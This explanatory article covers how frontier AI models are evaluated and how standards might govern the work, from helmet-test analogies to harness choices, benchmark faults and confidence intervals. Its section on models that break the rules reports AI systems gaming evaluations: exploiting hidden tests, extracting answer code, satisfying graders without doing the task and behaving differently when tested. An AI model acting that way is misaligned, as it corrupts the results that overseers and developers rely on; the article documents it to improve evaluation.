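# Standards for evaluating AI models and governing frontier systems

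## What is an evaluation standard?

An evaluation standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreed way to test what an AI model can do and how safe it is, report the results, and check that the testers did their job properly. The standards discussed here are for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Each law or company policy defines that group differently. Developers, government institutes and outside laboratories already test these models but have not agreed on how. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guideline for comment in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

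Product safety has a longer record than AI evaluation, and most of the vocabulary is easier to learn from a physical object, so this section uses a bicycle helmet as an example.

### The vocabulary, learned on a bicycle helmet

In the United States, every bicycle helmet must pass tests set by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). According to CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*, a tester needs at least eight helmets of each size. Two are kept at room temperature, two in the cold (−17 to −13 °C), two in heat (47 to 53 °C) and two under water, for 4 to 24 hours. The tester then straps a helmet onto a headform, a dummy head with an accelerometer inside, and drops it along a rail or guide wire onto an anvil that is flat like pavement, hemispherical or shaped like a curb. The helmet must hit the flat anvil at about 6.2 metres per second, which takes a drop of about two metres.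 The helmet fails if any sample's peak acceleration exceeds 300 g (300 times the acceleration of gravity).

An evaluation is any structured measurement of what a model or product does or can do. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) treats testing as one method of evaluation, which follows a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. For example, dropping helmets by such a procedure is a test, while asking fifty cyclists whether the helmet is comfortable is an evaluation but not a test. NIST also separates verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. NIST often abbreviates test, evaluation, verification and validation as TEVV. Usage of these terms has not settled, and NIST requested comments on how to define all four with its August draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for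 Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. CPSC's drop schedule for helmets works similarly. Four helmets take four impacts each, and the other four take one each on the curb anvil, so every design gets the same twenty impacts.

The harness is the software around the model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, and limits on time and spending. Its counterpart in the helmet test is the rig, with its headform, rail and anvils. Elicitation is the effort that testers make to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. The helmet tester instead looks for the helmet's worst performance, turning the headform so that the blow lands where the acceleration will probably be highest. In both tests, too little effort produces a reassuringly low number. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside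 testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that without good elicitation testers may miss abilities that a model has but does not display under default settings. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

A capability test measures what a model can do, dangerous or not. The helmet drop test is a capability test, since a helmet is meant to absorb a blow. A safety test assesses harm by examining a model's dangerous abilities, the safeguards around them, or its tendency to act against instructions. The helmet rules include modest safety tests too. They limit how far anything inside the shell may stick out to 2 mm, and they use a falling 4 kg weight to test whether the helmet can be pulled off the head.

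The International Network distinguishes several kinds of safety test from the automated capability tests in its guide. In red-team testing, people attack a system to find its weak points. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Human uplift studies compare what people achieve with a model to what they achieve with other tools, such as an internet search. In practice, capability and safety tests overlap. For example, the ability to find software vulnerabilities is both a selling point and a hazard, and the same test can measure it for either purpose.

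A score's meaning depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A helmet test uses peak acceleration in a dummy head as a proxy for injury to a real one, so the test is only as good as the link between the two. A set of science exam questions is also a proxy, but its link to the ability being tested may be harder to defend. A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer or an authority must act, and in the helmet test it is 300 g.

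### Standards, guidelines, codes, laws and company policies

The US Office of Management and Budget defines "standard" broadly in Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*. The definition covers rules, guidelines and characteristics for common and repeated use, along with terminology, test methods, performance requirements and labels. It excludes codes of ethics and standards of personal conduct. Almost any document on AI testing would meet this definition, so it is more useful to ask how people came to agree on a document and whom it binds.

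A formal standard is one that a recognised standards body produces by consensus. The main international bodies for AI are ISO and IEC, which work on it through a joint committee, and Europe has CEN and CENELEC. Under Circular A-119, a voluntary consensus process is open to any interested party, and no single interest dominates it. Participants get notice of meetings, time to study drafts and a fair hearing for their objections, and they can appeal if the procedure goes wrong. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. "Voluntary" means that nobody has to use the standard unless a law or contract requires it.

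A guideline is advice that one organisation publishes on its own authority. For example, anyone may comment on NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, but NIST decides what to keep. A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies sign, such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, as the International Network notes, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. A law binds companies whether or not they have signed anything. A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, which can also rewrite it. The important kind for frontier developers is the safety framework, a published policy that links thresholds to safeguards and decisions.

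Texts can move between these categories. Congress passed the Children's Bicycle Helmet Safety Act in 1994, and four years later CPSC issued a mandatory rule, the *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets*, with requirements derived from existing voluntary standards. Circular A-119 encourages this borrowing by directing federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Text also moves from government to private bodies, as when NIST staff write "zero drafts" for a private-sector committee that can propose them to ISO and IEC. Like the helmet standards, a voluntary text on AI testing may become the basis for legal requirements.

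In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that calls for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In November 2023, the British and American governments founded the first state institutes for testing advanced models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and governments agreed to link their institutes in what is now the International Network.

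The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It has since been renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, according to its web page. The wording matches an executive order to rename AI as "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on the US space agency. Documents from before October 2026 use the name CAISI.

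### Showing that a product meets the standard

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets a standard. Circular A-119 lists many ways to do this, from the supplier's own declaration to testing, inspection and certification. ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. In accreditation, another independent body formally recognises that the laboratory or auditor is competent to do the checking.

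Helmet makers issue their own certificates, based on what CPSC calls a reasonable testing program. They label every helmet, keep the test records for at least three years after certifying the last helmet in a production lot, and provide them within 48 hours if the commission's staff ask. The rules are stricter for children's products, which need tests by an outside laboratory that the commission accepts, as CPSC (2026) explained in a January notice. The laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for laboratory competence, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile.

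### The kinds of standard that AI evaluation could have

The helmet rules serve several purposes, which for AI may well be split among separate documents. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, an introduction from a British information service, sorts standards into types that include terminology, management processes, product testing and measurement. A slightly different grouping is more useful for evaluation. The AI examples below come from NIST, including its page on its zero drafts, and from two surveys: *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, and *International Standards on AI* from OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology.

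| Kind of standard | In the helmet rules | An example for AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | What counts as a bicycle helmet | ISO/IEC 23053, common terms for systems that use machine learning | OIML |
| Test method | Conditioning, anvils, impact speeds | NIST AI 800-2, practices for automated benchmarks (a draft guideline) | NIST |
| Minimum performance | No more than 300 g | ITU-T F.781.2, test protocols and evidence thresholds for medical AI software | ITU |
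| Reporting | Labels and test records | Zero draft on documentation, with lists of fields to publish about models and datasets | NIST |
| Management process | A reasonable testing program | ISO/IEC 42001, roles, risk processes and continuous improvement | ITU |
| Competence of testers | ISO/IEC 17025, for laboratories that test children's products | ISO/IEC 42006, competence of auditors of AI management systems | ITU |

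None of the AI documents in the table sets a pass mark for a frontier model. The closest one covers medical software, a much narrower product. A company could have all the roles and risk processes that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and still run weak tests. ISO/IEC 42006 concerns the people who audit those processes, and someone can be good at that work without being able to judge the quality of a test for knowledge of biological weapons.

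### From method to check

These pieces build on one another. A method yields evidence, someone compares the evidence with a threshold, the result leads to a decision, and someone checks each step. In the helmet example, the drop test records accelerations, and a design that exceeds the 300 g limit may not be sold. For a frontier model, a developer might use a documented harness to test for skill in cyberattacks, then compare the score with the threshold in its safety framework. If the score is too high, the developer would add safeguards or hold back the release. An outside auditor would check the work.

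Without a common method, each helmet maker would choose its own drop height and nobody could compare the figures. Evidence lets others check a pass instead of taking the maker's word for it. This is why CPSC wants the records, and why the International Network wants evaluators to keep full logs along with the model version, provider and settings.

A missing threshold is harder to notice because the testing itself can be excellent. The International Network leaves the interpretation of results out of its guide, so an evaluator who follows the guide exactly gets a sound result but no rule for deciding whether it is cause for concern.

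A threshold does little good if nobody acts on it. In January 2026, Bicycle Retailer (2026) reported that some 2,200 BeePrincess helmets violated federal requirements, including the one on impact. The seller had not agreed to a recall or offered customers any remedy, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) urged owners to cut the straps and throw the helmets away. That September, another seller recalled about 40 helmets that failed the same federal standard and offered refunds, according to CPSC's *Victgoal Recalls Bicycle Helmets Due to Risk of Serious Injury or Death* (2026).

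If no one checks the testing laboratories, a certification system can appear to work when it doesn't. In January 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) withdrew its acceptance from four Chinese laboratories that tested consumer products. Investigators found falsified test reports at one of them. Two had not told the commission that their accreditation had been lost or suspended. The fourth had certified furniture that later failed independent tip-over tests. Shoppers could not have distinguished these laboratories' certificates from reliable ones. The commission's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, had warned in 2022 that its accreditation process relied too heavily on laboratories' statements about themselves.

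A helmet behaves on the test rig much as it does on the road, but an AI model may behave differently when tested than in use. The International Network cautions that a model's behaviour may shift when cues in the input suggest a test, and that models sometimes score well through loopholes, such as searching for the answers online or disabling a check they would have failed. NIST expects many results to show likelihoods rather than certainties, and treats them as valid only for a limited time. Test equipment also matters more for AI models, because a better harness can make a model more capable, whereas a better rig does not make a helmet stronger. Two competent laboratories can therefore test the same model and report different scores.

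## Why do tests of the same model give different results?

A model's score depends partly on which harness, scoring rule and tasks the testers choose, and on what they do when the model breaks the rules. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, one such choice greatly changed the result.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model has to find out by trial and error what each move does and what counts as winning, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games.

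A model plays a game through a long series of requests, and the harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long, a step called compaction.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

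| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from runs at different effort levels, but this explains almost none of the gap. Effort changed the Standard score by up to 45 points and the Provider Adapter score by about three. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other run.

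ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable score because the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter uses features that a company designed for its own model, so it measures how well the model does with those features. ARC Prize now reports and labels both scores.

OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings customers get in its products.

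OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is good if the test is meant to measure what the product can do. The argument is even stronger for tests of dangerous abilities, where the Standard score could make a model seem safer than it is. Using the same harness for every model makes more sense for comparing developers, though it may not suit all models equally well. For example, OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and the Standard harness removes that access.

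Mixing the two kinds of score is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and mentions Astra's harness in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat.

### Credit for unfinished work

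Testers who agree on the harness can still disagree about how to score an unfinished task. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests models on 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the model has to read the policy, match receipts to bank records and change its plan when a new email arrives.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which give it a score *s* between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents that uses the same benchmark, spells out the two ways to combine the scores of *N* tasks:

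- Partial score = 100 × (sum of all *s*) / *N*
- Binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with *s* = 1) / *N*

An agent that gets halfway through every task has a partial score of 50 and a binary score of 0. An agent that finishes half the tasks and never starts the rest gets 50 on both.

The best model in the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6%. The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial score, 49.5% to 48.9%, but well behind on binary score, 13.0% to 18.2%. XLANG Lab introduced partial credit because a binary rule gives zero both to an agent that does nothing and to one that fails only the last check. It still uses the binary score as its main measure, which seems right for tasks like filing an expense claim, since a half-completed form won't be reimbursed.

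In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This isn't directly comparable with the 20.6% from June, because it is a partial score on a later release of the benchmark and covers only the tasks that work offline. According to *RSIAgent*, 82 of the 108 tasks do. One of the 82 failed during set-up in the *RSIAgent* tests, and the researchers counted it as zero, which slightly lowered both of their averages. Anthropic tested its own model on another version, with modified tasks and grading, according to OpenAI's footnotes.

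### Models that break the rules

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests frontier models, reports results as time horizons. It gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading the time horizon as how long the model itself can run.

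When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it included an exploit in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
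|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for a different skill from the one being tested. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

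METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The problem affects more than one model. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) describes a search for cheating in past tests by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the testers implemented it, regardless of what the model understood or intended. CAISI's *Background* chapter to the same write-up explains that a score is no longer valid whenever the solution violates the evaluator's intent.

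Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets information that reveals the answer. GPT-5, for example, found the solutions to some hacking challenges in online walkthroughs. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. CAISI asked GPT-4o to take down a server through a particular software vulnerability. The model instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success.

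Successful cheating was rare in most of these tests. It appeared in 0.3% of the logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and about the same share on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which includes the server task, it appeared in 4.8%. These are minimum figures because the search could have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. The figures cover models from 2025 and earlier. According to CyberScoop, UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat.

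Even a low rate of shortcuts can distort a comparison, because a model that takes them gains points over one that does the task as intended.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a real bug report from an open-source project and changes the code. Hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI built this set of 500 tasks in 2024 from an older benchmark, after three engineers had reviewed each candidate task. By February 2026, OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presented an audit.

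The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a model struggled with. If no model could pass the faulty tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

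The most common fault was that tests accepted only one particular implementation. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the bug report, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. For example, one bug report described a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

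OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's identification number. Such leaks raise scores while overly strict tests lower them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

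OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it.

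By then, the best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This may be partly because some tests are loose enough to accept an incomplete fix, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. A model may also have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task left out.

OpenAI was judging tests on which its own models compete, and it helped create one of them. The February audit looked only at tasks that its model often failed, so it was likely to find faults that made models look worse than they were. But OpenAI also published evidence that its own model had memorised answers, and it retracted its advice. Outsiders found problems with SWE-bench Pro too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the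 tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The faults therefore seem real, though the 30% figure is one company's estimate.

### Tests that share a name

Two tests of "reasoning" can give different results for the same model because they measure different abilities. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers deal with it. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from recent years and none later than 2024. They narrowed these down with help from an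 AI model, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 445 papers, each of which introduced a language-model benchmark.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

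More than a quarter of the benchmarks used material partly because it was easily available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with a mathematics exam whose writers chose convenient numbers because they expected students to work without calculators. A model that does well on the exam may still fail with larger numbers, and readers couldn't tell this from the score.

When two experts in the review independently assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many of the tests that frontier developers use, though it gives no evidence that those are better. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) continues this line of work by examining whether scores on 56 benchmarks agree with scores on tests of similar abilities and differ from scores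 on tests of different abilities.

### What a standard has to fix or have disclosed

The International Network (NAAIMES) excludes agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps, from its guide for outside testers because they raise further issues of harness design and test environment. The guide refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents instead.

A standard does not have to fix every choice in advance. Anyone who has the score for each task can calculate both the partial and the binary result, so disclosure is enough there. Nobody can convert a score from one harness to another without running the test again. On that basis, a standard would need to cover at least these points:

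- **Harness.** Fix one version for comparisons between models, including what the model remembers, its reasoning effort and its limits on steps and spending. Developers can add a second result with their own settings if they label it. Testers should also disclose their hardware, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, because it may affect coding scores.
- **Internet access.** Fix this for each benchmark. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre had run SWE-bench Verified online while others ran it offline, and discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts. It now runs coding tests offline. In hacking tests, models may install software packages and visit approved sites.
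- **Instructions to the model.** Fix the rules and state them in full. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench never told models that they had to use the vulnerability in question. The new ones do.
- **Cheating.** Fix the rule for counting it. Disclose how reviewers searched the transcripts, how many attempts they flagged and how the score changes under other rules.
- **Scoring.** Disclose the benchmark's release, the tasks included, the score for each task, the treatment of failed set-ups and any grading by another AI model.
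- **Task quality.** Disclose who checked the tasks, how they chose which ones to check and how many were faulty. Keep some tasks private, and test whether models have already seen the public ones.
- **The claim.** Disclose the definition of the ability, the reasons for thinking that the tasks represent it and the uncertainty of the score.

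## What should a standard for capability tests require?

NIST wrote its draft guideline AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, to help testers choose tasks, harnesses and scoring rules and explain those choices to others. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, for benchmarks that software can run and score without a person marking each answer. NIST drew on its experience testing frontier models with American AI companies, and wrote mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems.

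### Choosing what to measure

Testers should first record how they will use the results and which ability they want to measure, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). They should then note whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or is a proxy for it. They also have to decide what kind of performance matters. A company choosing a coding assistant may care about the average result, while "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior" (NIST draft, quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026).

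The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its guide for outside testers on the NIST draft and added practical checks. Testers should read some of the questions themselves. They should avoid benchmarks on which every strong model scores near the top, because these can no longer distinguish those models. Before the test, they should calculate how many questions they need to detect the difference they care about.

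Some abilities don't suit automated benchmarks. According to Smith, NIST recommends these benchmarks for tasks that are structured, easy to verify and stable over time. The benchmarks work less well when quality is a matter of opinion, when the task keeps changing or when a person works alongside the model. They are a good way to test whether a model can fix a known software bug, but not whether it helps a nurse make better decisions. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective and considers them most useful to testers who are short of time, expertise or money. The International Network warns that once testers have decided to automate, they may end up measuring whatever a machine can score instead of the ability they cared about.

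### Running the test

NIST's draft has four principles for designing a test: comparability between models, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation (its term for elicitation). Comparability can conflict with performance optimisation, as in the choice between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. The International Network recommends always scoring answers the same way, but allowing prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

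Tuning the prompts introduces its own error, because a tester who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score has partly selected for luck. The International Network therefore advises testers to set aside two to five of the benchmark's questions to explore the model's behaviour, use 70 to 80% to tune the prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. They should not look at the final set until they have finished tuning. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and testers with a large benchmark can reserve more of it for the final set.

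Several other practices in the guide catch faults that nobody would notice in the total score:

- Run each question more than once. A model's answers can vary even at "temperature zero", a setting that removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words.
- Record whether the model's safeguards were on. A refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model could have given the right one.
- If another AI model grades the answers, have people grade a sample of them too.
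- Compare a few early results with the developer's published scores. Hosting companies sometimes run the same model with a shorter memory or at lower numerical precision, which can make it worse.

### Reporting the result

According to Smith, NIST wants testers to give a confidence interval or standard error with each score and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. NIST's draft also suggests publishing results for individual questions and lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. The International Network adds preregistration, in which testers write down their plan and have it approved before they start work on the model. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report the most attractive one.

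NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2. The International Network completed its guide in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and the guide still links to NIST's initial draft. NIST has meanwhile worked on other kinds of evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's August draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests. A draft on uplift followed in November, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

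### Accuracy on these questions and on similar ones

If a model answers 74% of a benchmark's questions correctly, that figure can describe how it did on those particular questions, or estimate how it would do on the many similar questions the benchmark's makers could have asked. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the statistical guide AI 800-3 (February 2026), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. The estimate is usually about the same for both, but the uncertainty can be very different.

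Suppose a model answers each of a benchmark's 100 questions ten times. It always solves 50 of them, solves each of another 30 with probability 0.8 on each attempt, and never solves the other 20. Its expected score is (50 × 1 + 30 × 0.8 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 74%.

To find the uncertainty, let *n* be the number of questions, *k* the number of runs per question and *p* the model's chance of solving a given question. Two quantities describe how much the results vary:

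- *W*, the variation within questions, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.048 here, because only the 30 uncertain questions contribute.
- *B*, the variation between questions, is the average squared distance of *p* from 0.74. It is 0.5 × 0.26² + 0.3 × 0.06² + 0.2 × 0.74² = 0.1444.

The variance of the score is then:

- Benchmark accuracy: *W* / (*nk*)
- Generalised accuracy: *B* / *n* + *W* / (*nk*)

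The formula for benchmark accuracy leaves out *B* because the questions are fixed, so chance affects only the model's answers. For generalised accuracy, chance also affects which questions the benchmark includes.

In the example, the variance is 0.000048 for benchmark accuracy and 0.001492 for generalised accuracy. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the score, or about 1.4 points for these questions and 7.6 points for questions like them. The same model would give the following intervals with other numbers of questions and runs, if the mix of easy and hard questions stayed the same.

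| Questions | Runs of each | Total answers | 95% interval, these questions | 95% interval, similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±4.3 points | ±8.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±1.4 points | ±7.6 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ±0.4 points | ±7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.4 points | ±2.7 points |

Repeating the same 100 questions soon stops improving the estimate of a model's accuracy on similar questions. A tester who can collect 1,000 answers learns much more about general ability by asking 1,000 different questions than by asking 100 questions ten times. Setting questions aside for tuning also makes the estimate less precise. If only 25 of the 100 questions remain for the final score, the interval for accuracy on similar questions widens to about 15 points either way.

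Many testers divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n* and don't specify which accuracy they mean. NIST points out that this gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. The distinction matters most when two models have similar scores. In NIST's data, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could then truthfully claim that its model did better on a set of science questions without having shown that it is better at science in general.

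Even 7.6 points may understate the uncertainty. The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of all similar questions, but Bean and colleagues found that benchmark makers often choose material for convenience. The interval also doesn't account for the effect of a different prompt or harness. A standard should therefore require testers to state which accuracy they are reporting and what their interval leaves out.

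### What a mixed model adds

A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) is a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each AI model. In a simple version:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is again the chance of a correct answer. The method treats the difficulties as random draws, usually from a bell curve. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that weapons testers use mixed models too. A system may do better on some days than others, but testers want to know how it performs in general, so they treat the test days as a sample of all possible days. In an AI benchmark, the questions take the place of the days.

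NIST tried the method on results from 22 models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from the simpler calculation, but with narrower intervals. The method also showed which questions were hard. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry questions were the hardest for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The labels may be wrong, or the questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models.

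The method can also distinguish between two tasks with the same average. A group of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin task, their results varied less when they repeated a question, but more from one question to another. Someone trying to fix the penguin failures could look for what the hard questions have in common. On the logic task, more of the failures happened in some runs but not in others.

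The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. In the made-up benchmark, a bell curve would fit badly because the model always solves half the questions and never solves a fifth of them, and *p* can equal exactly 1 or 0 only if the gap between ability and difficulty is infinite. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of a GLMM's assumptions against the data, and it asks them to disclose the statistical model they use. Requiring that disclosure seems a better rule for a standard than requiring a GLMM.

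### Ten attempts at one long task

Some tests are so long and expensive that testers can run them only a few times. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, built to test whether a model can sustain a plan over many steps. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

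Ten attempts with each version are too few to conclude that the newer one is twice as good. The exact 95% interval for the success rate is about 7 to 65% for three completions and 26 to 88% for six. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a *p*-value of 0.37, meaning that if both versions were equally good and finished nine of the twenty attempts between them, a gap of three or more would appear 37% of the time. Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, the testers would need about 42 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so running that many would be expensive.

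UK AISI had other reasons to think that the newer version was stronger. For example, it completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before. AISI also records how many steps a model completes, which is more informative than recording only whether it finished. The earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both averages come from ten attempts, so a report should also give their uncertainty.

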